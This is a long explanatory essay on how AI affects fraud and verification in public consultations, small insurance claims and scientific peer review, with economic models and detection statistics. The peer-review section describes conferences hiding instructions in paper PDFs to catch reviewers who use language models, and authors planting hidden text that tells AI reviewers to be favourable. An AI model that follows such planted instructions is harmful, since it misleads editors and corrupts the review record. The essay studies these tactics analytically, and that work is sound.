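The purpose of software that analyzes public comments matters as much as its accuracy. If it sorts comments by argument, it would put a thousand reworded copies of one objection into a single group, where they could do little harm, but if it tallies supporters and opponents, it counts those copies as a thousand opponents.

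Fake comments can also discredit real ones. Dylan Plummer, a Sierra Club campaigner, warns in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that as agencies receive more AI comments, all comments will become less credible. This can hurt either side. Some of the 20,000 people named on the heater emails may really have opposed the rules, and officials now have a reason to discount their views.

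### Help for people who seldom comment

Writing to an agency has always been harder for some people than for others. *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that AI has helped people draft comments and prepare testimony, and may be especially valuable to people with disabilities. It also describes Objector, a British service that scans planning applications for grounds to object, ranks those grounds by likely impact, and writes letters and speeches. Its founders, a couple in Kent, estimated that they had spent hundreds of hours navigating the planning system to oppose a conversion near their home.

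An objection based on actual planning policy deserves an answer, however the resident wrote it. A resident can write one in minutes, but an official may need much longer to check it. The service also makes a detailed objection weaker evidence that its author has studied the case, so officials have to check the details to find out whether they are right.

*AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy*, published by AI Frontiers, considers AI agents that could learn a person's views and act on them. It argues that very little information now passes between people and their representatives, and that AI could change this. Such an agent might tell a city council about a broken crossing that its owner would never have found time to report. It might also submit opinions that its owner has never considered. An official could then be reading a model's guess about the views of a real citizen who agreed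 to the arrangement.

Making petitions easier to write does not always lead more people to start them. After Change.org introduced an AI writing tool, the number of people starting petitions roughly followed its earlier trend. Most people who never start a petition may not want one, or may not believe that it would work.

### Checking the senders

Some US agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written, according to Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). As with reviews, even a system that detected AI writing perfectly would reject honest people who had used AI and accept a form letter submitted under a stolen name.

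A California law that the governor signed on September 30, 2026, forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency. It also declares that an AI system is not a "person" under the state's laws on public participation (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). People may still use AI for their own comments, as long as they do not send many more than an ordinary person would.

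The ban on impersonation addresses the lie itself, but only when the liar uses AI. It would not cover lead generators who pasted copied names under a form letter or, if CiviClick is telling the truth about its methods, the heater campaign. The law also lets agencies use the detection tools that California requires large AI developers to provide. The committee's analysis describes these as tools for audio, images and video, so they may not help much with an ordinary email.

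Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill. Oakland Privacy pointed out that people are allowed to speak to local bodies in California without giving their real names, and that officials could hardly tell which comments came from humans without invading people's privacy. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could ignore an inconvenient person by declaring them an AI.

Identity checks involve the same trade-off. The air district has considered a secure portal for comments and a system requiring human verification for every submission. Kelly Hickler, a planner interviewed by *Planning Magazine*, prefers to ask for something small, such as a zip code, because heavier checks may frighten people away. A zip code can help an agency sort comments by area, but anyone with a stolen mailing list already has the zip codes of the people on it. A code mailed to the commenter's home would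 be much harder to get around, but it would cost money, take days and exclude people without a stable address. Proof of personhood, a credential showing that an account belongs to one real human, might eventually serve the same purpose less intrusively. Nader Afzalan, a planning researcher, suggests letting people comment anonymously once the agency has validated them.

An agency can also check only a random sample of people. The air district's attempt failed because only about 3% of the people it contacted replied. At that rate, it would have to contact about 3,400 people to get 100 replies, and the result would still be doubtful because the other 3,300 hadn't answered. Staff would learn more by choosing 100 people and trying each of them by telephone and post until nearly all had answered. If 90 did, the ten missing answers could change the estimated share of fakes in that sample by at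 most ten percentage points.

Campaign companies could do some of this work. New York's attorney general recommended that agencies hold advocacy groups and their vendors accountable for comments they submit on other people's behalf. An agency could accept bulk comments only from companies that keep a record of each person's consent, and then contact a random fifty of the people named. If one comment in ten were fake, those fifty would include at least one fake more than 99% of the time. One person who denied consenting might have forgotten, but several denials would justify setting the whole batch aside, and that risk would give companies a reason to be careful.

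Sampling the comments cannot show what people who never wrote think, so officials have to choose whom to ask. A citizens' panel does this by inviting residents at random, giving them evidence from both sides and paying them to discuss it for several days. Someone with 20,000 borrowed names cannot use them to get onto the panel if the organizers draw from their own list of addresses and meet the people they select. Bad evidence can still mislead the panel, and the residents who accept may differ from those who decline. A panel is too slow and expensive for routine decisions, but an agency could reasonably afford one for a rule that affects ten million heaters.

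## Insurance claims

An insurer can send somebody to inspect the damage, but visits cost money, so insurers investigate large or suspicious claims. They pay many small ones based on photographs, receipts and a plausible story, all of which AI can now fabricate.

### From report to payment

Suppose a woman spills coffee on a £400 laptop and claims on her home insurance. The insurer first checks its own records to see whether she has a policy, whether it covers accidental damage and how often she has claimed before. Nothing she writes can change these facts. The insurer then asks what happened, and she uploads two photographs and a receipt. Unless something looks odd, the insurer accepts them and pays her without examining the laptop, calling the shop or otherwise verifying the accident.

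Insurers also have a duty to act quickly. *Insurance Fraud Issues Challenges* (2019), from New Zealand's Insurance Fraud Bureau, explains that an insurer shows good faith mainly by cooperating with the claimant and settling promptly and generously.

Paying small claims unchecked also makes financial sense. If examining a laptop costs £150 and 5% of £400 claims are false, checking 1,000 claims would cost £150,000 and save at most £20,000. The checks would pay for themselves only if more than 37.5% of the claims were false. A £500 investigation of a £10,000 claim breaks even if 5% of such claims are false. These sums leave out deterrence. More people may lie once they learn that nobody checks.

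### Paying to check, or relying on the cost of lying

The economist Robert Townsend analyzed this kind of problem in 1979, in a model called costly state verification. The policyholder knows how large the loss was, but the insurer can find out only by paying for an audit. Lammers and Schiller (2010) describe this as one of the two main models of insurance fraud. Both models assume that policyholders are selfish and lie whenever they expect to gain by it.

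If lying has no downside for policyholders, the insurer cannot pay different amounts for different unaudited losses, because everyone would report whichever loss paid most. It must pay the same amount, possibly zero, for all of them. With a deductible, the policyholder bears small losses, and the insurer audits and covers larger ones. But the model does not explain why a real insurer would pay £400 for a laptop and £250 for a phone without examining either. That works only if most people are honest or lying has a large enough downside.

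The other model, costly state falsification, assumes that lying is costly. Jeffrey Lacker and John Weinberg developed it in 1989, and Crocker and Morgan's *Is Honesty the Best Policy?* (1998) applied it to insurance. In their version, the insurer cannot audit the size of the loss, but the policyholder has to spend resources to exaggerate it.

An insurance contract can still work when policyholders exaggerate their claims. Suppose that adding £100 to a claim costs a policyholder the equivalent of £25 in time, paperwork and worry, and that doubling the exaggeration quadruples the cost. The policy pays 80p for each pound claimed. A policyholder who cares only about money exaggerates until adding another pound would cost her more than 80p, which happens at £160. On a real loss of £1,000, she claims £1,160 and receives £928, and on a real loss of £2,000, she claims £2,160 and receives £1,728.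 Everyone exaggerates by the same amount, so larger losses still bring larger payments, and the insurer can allow for the exaggeration in its premiums.

Now suppose that AI cuts the cost of exaggerating to a tenth:

| Cost of adding £100 | Payment per £1 claimed | Exaggeration | Claim on a £1,000 loss | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £25 | 80p | £160 | £1,160 | £928 |
| £2.50 | 80p | £1,600 | £2,600 | £2,080 |
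| £2.50 | 8p | £160 | £1,160 | £93 |

With the same policy, she exaggerates by £1,600 and makes a large profit from her accident. To bring the exaggeration back to £160, the insurer would have to pay only 8p in the pound, leaving most of her loss uncovered. As the cost of exaggerating approaches zero, the insurer can safely offer only a fixed payment, whatever the size of the claim, as in Townsend's model. It then has to check claims or stop covering losses that are too small to check.

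Tolerating exaggeration is also unfair to honest people. Under the original policy, someone who truthfully claims £1,000 gets £800, which is £128 less than the exaggerator with the same loss. *Insurance Fraud and Optimal Claims Settlement Strategies* (Crocker and Tennyson, 2002) derives a similar pattern for liability insurers that cannot deter lying by auditing. Their best strategy is to underpay at the margin, although expected litigation costs limit how much they can underpay.

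The best insurance contract also depends on how easily the insurer can check a loss. In *Hardball and the soft touch*, the economists Eric Bond and Keith Crocker consider policyholders who can make checking more expensive, for example by obstructing it. In their model, the best contract overpays easy-to-check losses and underpays hard-to-check ones, so that people have less reason to obstruct. A cracked windshield used to be easy to check from a photograph. If photographs stop being good evidence, it becomes hard to check, even when the driver has done nothing wrong.

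### Checking some claims at random

Insurers can also check a random share of claims. If an insurer could commit to checking enough of them, it could deter calculating liars completely. But its inspectors would then find no fraud, and it would be tempted to stop checking to save money. Pierre Picard modeled this problem in 1996, and Martin Boyer's dissertation, *Models of insurance fraud*, also studies insurers that cannot commit to auditing.

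Suppose claims are for £3,000 each, and a £150 check always exposes a lie. If fewer than 5% of claims are false, checking costs more than it saves, so the insurer stops checking and more people lie. If more than 5% are false, the insurer checks every claim and people no longer gain by lying. Fraud therefore settles at 5%, and the insurer checks just enough claims that liars break even on average.

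In this model, when false claims become cheaper to prepare, the insurer checks more claims but fraud doesn't increase. If a liar who is caught loses £3,000 and a false claim costs £300 to prepare, the insurer has to check 45% of claims. If preparation becomes free, it has to check 50%, but the share of false claims stays at 5%. If forged photographs instead make the £150 check useless and the insurer has to send an engineer for £450, the share of false claims rises to 15%. AI could therefore do more harm by raising the cost of checking claims than by lowering the cost of preparing false ones.

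The model holds only if enough people are willing to lie, and conscience may keep fraud well below these levels. But larger gains seem to affect what people claim. Lammers and Schiller cite Georges Dionne and Robert Gagné's study of Canadian car insurance. Some policies in the study would replace a stolen car with a new one for two years. Drivers with this cover were more likely to report a theft near the end of that period, when the difference in value between their old car and a new one was greatest.

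### Inflating, inventing and staging

Most research finds that opportunistic insurance fraud is more common than planned criminal fraud, according to Sharon Tennyson's review, *Moral, social, and economic dimensions of insurance claims fraud*. The Association of British Insurers reports that exaggerated losses were the most common type of fraud that British insurers detected in 2024, worth £466 million.

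Among types of insurance fraud, AI helps most directly with inflating a real loss. The policyholder, the policy and the accident are all genuine, so the insurer's records support the claim. The claimant only has to falsify the size of the dent or the price on the receipt, which an AI image editor can do in a minute. Without such tools, the claimant might have had to damage the car further or find a garage willing to write a false estimate.

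Claims Journal's *Study Shows Consumer Willingness to Edit Claim Images* (2026) reports that 36% of 1,000 US consumers surveyed said they would consider editing a claim photo or document. The share was 55% among Gen Z and 12% among baby boomers. The survey came from Verisk, which sells fraud detection to insurers. It asked about a "small, rule-bending edit", which some people may have understood as brightening a dark picture. The results don't show how many people have made such an edit.

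People who exaggerate an insurance claim can lose the whole payout, not just the amount they added. Aviva (2026), one of Britain's largest insurers, says that it rejects entire home claims when it finds fraud in them. Someone who adds £200 to a real £2,000 loss therefore risks losing the £2,000, and will lose money on average if the chance of being caught is above about 9%. But this deters only people who know about it. Honest John's *AI-doctored images behind 71% surge in fraudulent insurance claims* (2026) reports a survey by the insurer Admiral in which 27% of respondents did not realize that acts such as exaggerating a claim are illegal, and only 19% said that fear of legal consequences would discourage them.

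Inventing a loss takes more evidence than exaggerating a real one, because nothing happened. Between May 2021 and January 2022, a man named Johnson claimed for burglaries in Shetland and Goole that never happened. He listed MacBooks, fishing equipment and large amounts of collectible Lego, and supported the claims with false identities and forged documents. The insurer AXA paid him more than £14,000 on four claims, according to the City of London Police. A patient forger could therefore do this before ChatGPT was released. Language models and image generators let people with less patience or skill make the same forgeries.

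Small invented claims can add up. The force's other recent cases include a £31,000 pet insurance fraud involving more than 30 fake dog deaths, and £300,000 of false medical claims on travel insurance, for which a man received four and a half years in prison. The dog claims averaged roughly £1,000 each, an amount an insurer might pay without much investigation. But anyone who repeats a fraud has to buy policies, under their own name or a false one, and each policy leaves a payment record. AI does not remove that expense, although the law firm DAC Beachcroft warns that selling policies online, without a human underwriter, increases the risk that buyers misrepresent themselves.

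Staging an accident takes cars, drivers and often witnesses. In one of Aviva's cases, fraudsters deliberately caused a collision and claimed £470,000 for inflated injuries and replacement cars. Video showed that none of the witnesses in court had been at the scene. The case collapsed, and a court later convicted two sisters of conspiracy to defraud. AI can write consistent witness statements, but it cannot remove a camera's footage or answer cross-examination for a witness who was not at the scene.

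AI can let some fraudsters invent an accident instead of staging one. Aviva reports that people use it to fabricate accident scenes. This works best when the claim involves nobody else. If the claim names another driver, that driver's insurer will ask for their account, and a driver who isn't part of the fraud will say there was no accident.

Alger and Ma (2003) modeled insured people who might collude with a service provider, such as a doctor, and found that a contract designed to prevent collusion is worthwhile only if the provider is quite likely to be dishonest. An insurer that deals mostly with honest doctors can reasonably take the risk of collusion. But a patient with a convincing forged invoice doesn't need a dishonest doctor, so doctors' honesty protects the insurer much less. The insurer can restore that protection by calling the clinic or paying it directly.

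### What the fraud figures measure

British insurers detected £1.34 billion of fraudulent claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before (Hughes, 2026, *Insurance fraud hits £1.34bn as criminals target bigger payouts*). The number of these claims fell by 2.7% to 93,900, of which 51,900 were motor insurance claims, but their average value rose to £14,300.

These ABI figures count only the fraud that insurers found. The fall in numbers is also too small to mean much, because published counts for the same year differ by about as much. For 2024, the ABI's page gives 98,400 claims, while Insurance News' *UK industry on offensive as fraud costs climb* gives more than 96,500, which fits the 2.7% fall. For 2023, early reports gave 84,400 and the ABI later gave 88,100.

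The number of detected claims fell and their average value rose, the opposite of what we would expect if AI were mainly producing many small lies that insurers caught. But insurers check small claims least, so a large increase in successful small lies might not appear in these figures at all. Insurers may also be more likely to detect fraud in expensive claims. *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims* (Simms, 2026) reports that Zurich's UK business found £109.3 million of fraud in 12 months across only 4,359 claims, or about £25,000 per claim.

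A record fraud total can have causes other than more lying. Aviva's total for 2025, more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million, included Direct Line for the first time because Aviva had bought the company that July. The specialist insurer Ecclesiastical said its "fraud detection rate" rose from 8.3% to 13.8% in a year, according to Insurance Times' *Claims director says insurer is ‘committed to tackling fraud’*. This rate cannot be the share of all lies that Ecclesiastical caught, because nobody knows how many it missed. Ecclesiastical credited the increase to staff training, so the increase probably reflects better detection rather than more fraud. The same caution applies to the 71% surge in Honest John's headline, whatever part AI played in it.

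Insurers also report different trends. Aviva saw fraudsters moving from staged collisions to exaggerated claims, and the value of the motor fraud it detected rose by 39%, excluding Direct Line. But staged crashes surged at Allianz UK, according to *Allianz UK flags sharp rise in insurance fraud* (Recamara, 2026). Both could be right, because each company sees only its own customers and the fraud its investigators look for.

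None of these totals shows how much fraud involves AI. Aviva reports a growing number of claims with AI-generated images and manipulated documents, but gives no count. In Verisk's survey of 300 claims professionals, 98% agreed that AI editing tools were fueling a rise in digital media fraud, though this measures their opinion, not the number of cases. DAC Beachcroft, which advises insurers, has seen a significant increase in sophisticated false documents, including invoices, estimates and email chains.

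DAC Beachcroft has also noticed claimants who seem to use AI to answer an insurer's follow-up questions. This may matter more than a forged receipt, because investigators ask such questions to expose contradictions, and a language model with the whole file can help a liar stay consistent. The firm suspects AI partly because the answers use generic language, but an honest claimant who is nervous about writing to an insurer might send the same kind of answer. A telephone interview would give the investigator better evidence than the style of a written answer.

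Much insurance fraud still requires no AI. In Insurance Business' *Sword of Damocles falls*, Gill, a former New South Wales police officer who led a major operation against insurance fraud, calls Australia's organized criminals "very organised but not particularly sophisticated". They reuse the same vehicles, damage photographs and injury claims with several insurers, counting on the companies not to compare claims.

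### Checking the damage instead of the picture

Software can look for signs that someone has edited or generated an image, but it can flag more honest claimants than dishonest ones because honest claims greatly outnumber false ones. Suppose that 2% of 100,000 claims contain a doctored photograph, and the software catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It would flag 1,800 dishonest claimants and 4,900 honest ones, so almost three-quarters of those flagged would have done nothing wrong. The software would also miss a genuine photograph of somebody else's car, or of a dent that was there before the accident.

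An insurer can require claimants to take photos inside its own app, which records the time and place and does not accept files from elsewhere. This blocks the simplest edits, but it cannot show when the damage happened, and a determined liar might photograph an edited image on a screen. It also makes claiming harder for honest people who have no suitable phone, or who had to throw out a soaked carpet before they thought about insurance.

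On a live video call, the insurer can ask for something the claimant did not prepare, such as opening the car door or turning the laptop over to show its serial number. A dishonest claimant currently has to fake the object from every angle, in real time, while answering questions, though video software may eventually be able to do this. A ten-minute call costs far less than sending an engineer, but it still takes staff time.

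The insurer can ask for the broken laptop instead of a picture. Collecting it might cost £15, and a person who invented the accident would have nothing to send. Repairing or replacing the laptop instead of paying cash also makes the lie less valuable, because few people want a second laptop as much as they want £400. Neither method works for stolen goods, because the claim is that the object is missing.

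Shared records help insurers detect repeated fraud, however good each forgery is. According to ITIJ, the Insurance Council of Australia is building a national platform with the companies EXL and Shift Technology to help insurers share fraud patterns and run joint investigations, starting with motor insurance. Similar schemes exist in Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong. If someone claims for the same car accident with three insurers, a shared database can reveal it in seconds. Image generators partly weaken this defense, because a fraudster can make a new photograph for every claim instead of reusing one, but vehicle registrations, bank accounts and addresses are harder to vary. Someone with an ordinary history who exaggerates a claim for the first time would not stand out in shared records.

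This problem also arises outside insurance. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) notes that employers reimburse expenses from pictures of receipts. An employer can easily give staff a company card instead and compare each receipt with the bank's record of the payment. That would expose an invented taxi ride but not a private dinner described as a business meeting. A shop that refunds broken goods based on a photograph can ask for the goods back, but for a £10 mug the postage may cost nearly as much as the refund.

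### What suspicion costs honest claimants

British insurers can refuse a claim for fraud without proving it beyond reasonable doubt. In *DRN 5844286*, a decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, the ombudsman held that the insurer only had to show that fraud was more likely than not. The insurer did not have to decide whether the claimant had staged the incident or exaggerated it. Engineers' reports and photographs supported its case.

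This standard allows mistakes. If an insurer refused every claim that it correctly judged 60% likely to be fraudulent, four in ten of the people it refused would be honest. A flag from image software would often be even weaker evidence. In the example of 100,000 claims, a flagged claim has only a 27% chance of being false, so a flag could justify a telephone call but not a refusal.

Claimants can find it hard to prove their innocence. In the Financial Ombudsman Service case *DRN 4468282*, an insurer refused a woman's claim as fraudulent. She objected that it had failed to obtain security camera footage, which she said would have shown the incident. An investigator initially found the refusal fair but proposed that the insurer pay her £150 for delays, on top of the £50 it had offered. The case shows how much can depend on evidence that neither side has, though it doesn't show that the accusation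 was wrong.

Sarah Durkin, director of investigation at Woodgate & Clark, worries that people are dismissing genuine claim footage as AI-generated (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*). An honest driver whose only evidence is a dashcam recording could then be unable to prove their claim.

Delay also harms people whose claims eventually succeed. Someone waiting three weeks for a car repair may have to rent a car or miss work, and a family whose boiler breaks in January may have no heat while the insurer investigates. Harsh treatment may also encourage fraud. Picard and Jean-Marc Bourgeon have modeled policyholders whose honesty depends on how their insurer behaves, including whether it looks for excuses to deny claims. If people exaggerate because they expect the insurer to underpay them, treating them with more suspicion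 could make them exaggerate more.

Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, publishes data on how often insurers accept claims, how much they pay and how many complaints they receive. An insurer whose acceptance rate fell sharply after it installed new image software would deserve a closer look, though the FCA says that companies report acceptance of home claims inconsistently. The insurer could test the software more directly by picking a random hundred of the claims it flagged, inspecting the damage in person and publishing how many were genuine. In the meantime, it could pay the undisputed part of each claim, so that a dispute over £200 does not delay £2,000 for a new boiler.

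## Peer review

Scientific journals almost never inspect an experiment the way an insurer can inspect a car when it doubts a claim. An editor asks a few researchers in the field to judge whether a manuscript's methods suit the question and its results support the conclusions. These reviewers trust that the data exist and that the listed authors did the work. The editor trusts that each reviewer has read the paper and has no private arrangement with its authors.

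*Addressing researcher fraud* reports that psychologists who studied past frauds concluded that scientists do not expect colleagues to falsify data, and so do not look for signs of it in manuscripts. The article calls peer review generally ineffective at detecting fraud. Journals relied instead on the effort needed to fake a paper, which took knowledge of the field and weeks of writing. Faking a review also took some work, because reviewers had to read at least part of the paper to say anything specific about it.

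### Papers for sale

Paper mills are businesses that sell author positions on ready-made papers, many of which contain fabricated results. *BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) collects 18,710 advertisements that seven such businesses had posted since 2020. The median price was $788 for the first author's position and $420 for the fifth. At median prices, selling the first five positions on one paper would bring in about $3,000.

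Customers are mainly paying for publication. The advertisements usually name a journal or give its rank, and some mills collude with editors to get papers accepted. One editor was offered $3,000 for each accepted paper from a particular mill. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (Shan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of $15 per paper for an AI system that goes from initial idea to finished manuscript. A mill that pays an editor thousands of dollars per paper therefore saves relatively little when writing becomes cheap, as does a review broker who still has to pay for accounts.

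A few editors can do a lot of damage. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) identified 45 editors at the journal *PLOS ONE*, 0.25% of the total, with suspicious records. They had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of those it later retracted. The researchers picked them out largely because of their retractions, so their share of retractions was bound to be high. But 25 of the 45 had also written papers that the journal retracted, and one group of them sent most of their own submissions to one another.

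Paper mills also change journals when an index of reputable journals drops the ones they use. One business, ARDA, guaranteed publication in 14 journals in January 2018 and in 86 by March 2024. When the index Scopus dropped several of these journals, ARDA took them off its website and added others. One journal on ARDA's list, which covered HIV/AIDS care, published an article about roasting hazelnuts that a competent reviewer is unlikely to have approved.

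### Counting suspicious papers

Richardson and colleagues found that the number of suspected paper-mill articles doubled every 1.5 years, while the number of all scientific papers doubled every 15 years. Part of the growth could be because more people were looking for fakes. According to The New York Times (2025), the researchers estimate that the true number may be 100 times the number identified so far.

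The best recent figures for a single field come from Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*. They trained a text classifier on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted paper-mill articles and as many presumably genuine ones, then ran it on 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024. It flagged 261,245 (9.87%) as resembling paper-mill products.

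The classifier makes errors, so the share of papers it flagged may differ from the share that are fake. In two tests, it caught 87% of the paper-mill articles and wrongly flagged 4% and 1% of the presumably genuine ones. If those error rates held across the literature, paper mills would have produced roughly 7% to 10% of cancer papers. Scancar and colleagues calculate that if the true share is 10%, about 30% of the flagged papers could be false alarms.

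The error rates may be higher for ordinary honest papers. Most of the genuine examples came from four leading journals or from Nordic and Taiwanese researchers, and few came from mainland China. The classifier flagged 36% of papers from Chinese institutions, and some of these may simply share a style of writing with the retracted papers. Most of the paper-mill articles in the tests came from China, so it isn't surprising that 90% of those the classifier missed were Chinese, though Scancar and colleagues take some reassurance from this.

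The number of flagged papers peaked in 2022 and then fell slightly. Publishers may have started to keep more of them out, and the index of papers was incomplete for the latest years. But ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and paper mills that use language models no longer need the templates that the classifier learned to recognize. AI could therefore have increased the number of fabricated papers while reducing the number flagged.

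Invented references are easier to count. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), researchers at Columbia University found that about one in 277 biomedical papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that did not exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. An invented reference suggests that neither the authors nor the reviewers looked it up, though it doesn't prove that the data are false.

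Journals do retract papers, but slowly. In October 2026, the journal *Bioengineered* retracted 119 articles amid an investigation into suspected paper-mill activity, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026). The index Web of Science had dropped the journal more than a year earlier. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of the 2,213 papers that Richardson and colleagues linked through duplicated images. Meanwhile, other people rely on the results. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cite studies from one suspected mill, according to Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026).

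### Asking for the data

In *Confronting the inevitable*, Singer (2025) observes that the cost of producing another fraudulent paper is falling toward zero while peer review remains expensive. Journals therefore need checks that cost a fabricator more than they cost the journal.

Editors at *PLOS Medicine* want authors to share their data and call this sharing a frontline defense against fraud (Lumbard and Routledge, 2025, *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools*). A fraudster who must publish the records of 400 patients has to invent far more than one who publishes only averages, and other researchers can check the records for copied rows or impossible values. AI weakens this defense too, because a model can write a program that generates realistic records in minutes. It can also produce a new image every time, as with insurance photographs.

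A journal could also check records that somebody else keeps. It could ask the hospital whether its ethics committee approved the study, or request the invoice for sequencing the samples and confirm it with the company that did the work. Checking every paper would be slow and would burden small laboratories most, but a journal could check a small random sample of the papers it is about to accept.

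Software can also help editors decide which papers to check closely. Three journals now run Scancar and colleagues' classifier on the cancer papers they receive. They never reject a paper on the classifier's result alone, and they do not tell authors when a paper is flagged, so that paper mills cannot learn how to avoid detection.

### Two phrases out of 170,000

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is one of the large conferences where AI researchers publish their main results. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the two sets of rules ICML gave reviewers for 2026. Policy A banned any use of language models in reviewing. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand the paper and polish the review. Reviewers stated a preference, and Policy A applied only to those who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

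The organizers then hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission, visible to a language model but not to a human reader, to include two phrases in the review. For each paper, the organizers drew the two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. When both appeared in a Policy A review, a person checked that the reviewer was not just pointing out the hidden text.

They found 795 such reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference, by 506 reviewers. ICML deleted these reviews. Many authors had to provide a reviewer to have their papers considered, and 398 of the 506 were reviewing to meet this requirement. ICML rejected their 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. It also removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews.

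The chance of a false alarm was tiny. A list of 170,000 phrases contains about 14.4 billion pairs. If an honest review happened to include five phrases from the list, they would make ten pairs, and the chance that one of these was the pair hidden in that paper would be about 1 in 1.4 billion. Across 80,000 such reviews, roughly the number at ICML, the chance of even one false match would be about 1 in 18,000. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 1 in 10,000.

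This calculation doesn't depend on how a reviewer writes, because someone with formal or clumsy English is no more likely than anyone else to guess two phrases that the organizers drew at random.

However, the method caught only careless users, who gave the PDF to a model and pasted the answer into the form without removing the phrases. Reviewers could avoid detection by copying out the paper's text, rewriting the answer or searching the PDF for hidden text, and the method was public knowledge for almost all of the review period. Models also sometimes failed to follow the instruction, although most followed it in more than 80% of the organizers' tests. Allowing for those failures alone would raise the 795 to as many as 1,000, and nobody knows how many users were more careful.

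Agarwal and colleagues stress that they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. The reviewers' offense was breaking a rule they had agreed to. Policy A prohibited reviews written by a model, however insightful, but not lazy reviews written by a human. This made the decision much easier to defend, because the organizers had to prove only that someone had used a model. Because they did not judge quality, the 795 reviews are weak evidence of how much AI helps or harms reviewing.

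The penalty was large compared with the gain. A reviewer who saved an afternoon risked losing, for themselves and any co-authors, a paper that had taken months. The other 108 reviewers were not reviewing in return for having a paper considered, so they had much less to lose.

### Objections to the trap

NeurIPS, another large AI conference, also hid instructions in papers in 2026. It bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots because the papers are confidential. Sören Auer, a computer scientist reviewing for it, wrote that such a trap "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on", according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026).

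The trap also nearly got a paper wrongly rejected. Auer sometimes converts papers to Word documents, which can make hidden text visible. He found a hidden instruction in one paper, assumed that the authors had planted it to influence AI reviewers, and initially rejected the paper. He changed his mind after finding similar text in a second paper. He thinks other reviewers may have made the same mistake without realizing it. NeurIPS says it told every reviewer who reported the text not to penalize the paper.

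Sara Atito, another reviewer, found the same instruction in all four papers she had to review. The requested phrases included "The claims of the paper", which an honest reviewer could easily write. ICML's false-alarm calculation depends on drawing rare combinations separately for each paper, so it would not apply to a common phrase that the organizers used repeatedly. NeurIPS declined to discuss the details, saying doing so would make the method less effective.

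Atito also argues that people blame reviewers too much for problems that such traps cannot solve. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, replies that researchers there overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of getting reviews pasted from AI. Both could be right, since a conference can punish careless reviewers and still give the rest too much work.

### AI-written reviews and papers

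ICML's 1% is far below an estimate for another conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran detection software on the public reviews for ICLR 2026. It classified 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and found some use of AI in more than half. Emi works for Pangram, which sells the software. When Emi tested it on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, it classified none of them as fully AI-generated. That is reassuring, but the test could not cover people whose writing has since come to resemble a chatbot's.

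The two figures measure different things. ICML counted only reviewers who had agreed not to use AI and were then caught by an easily avoided trap. ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI for spelling and grammar, but having a model write the whole review could violate its code of ethics.

Emi also found that the more a reviewer had used AI, the higher the score tended to be. Using AI only for wording should not change the score, so Emi inferred that many reviewers had let the model judge the paper. The pattern could also arise because lenient or inexperienced reviewers rely more on AI.

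When reviewers let a model judge papers, dishonest authors can try to manipulate the review. Some have added hidden text to their papers instructing AI reviewers to be favorable. If 21% of reviews come straight from a model, a paper with four reviews has about a 61% chance of getting at least one of them. Adding the text takes seconds, but it might not work, because a model that will include a harmless phrase may not change its verdict, and organizers can search for hidden text. Hidden text doesn't affect reviewers who read the paper themselves.

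ICLR used AI-detection software only to choose which papers and reviews to examine. Because detectors make mistakes, it acted only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. Reviewers who submitted reviews with these problems could have their own papers rejected. Because this approach relies on errors in the text, it can also catch careless human writers, but it misses AI reviews with no obvious errors.

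NeurIPS (2026) relied much more heavily on software in its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. It required people to write these papers themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes, and to state how they had used it. The organizers split each of the 969 submissions into passages of about 100 words and calculated the share that Pangram's software attributed to AI.

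| Share of passages attributed to AI | Further grounds | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | Such as another rejected paper by one of the authors | Rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | Authors denied using AI or did not declare it | Rejected | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Rejected unless the authors could show they had complied | 123 |

The organizers rejected 178 of the 969 papers (18.4%) and asked for evidence about 123 more (12.7%). They had first tested the software on passages from ten older papers, where it flagged the clearly forbidden kinds of AI editing and none of the permitted kinds. That test was too small to reveal a low error rate, and a 1% error rate would mean about ten wrongly flagged papers.

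Each of the 123 groups of authors had to supply an online version history of its paper, showing a draft with the main content before any AI editing, the text just after the heaviest editing, and the final version. They also had to show that AI had added nothing of substance and that they had checked its changes. NeurIPS put the burden of proof on authors because reviewers would otherwise have to work out which ideas a person had thought through.

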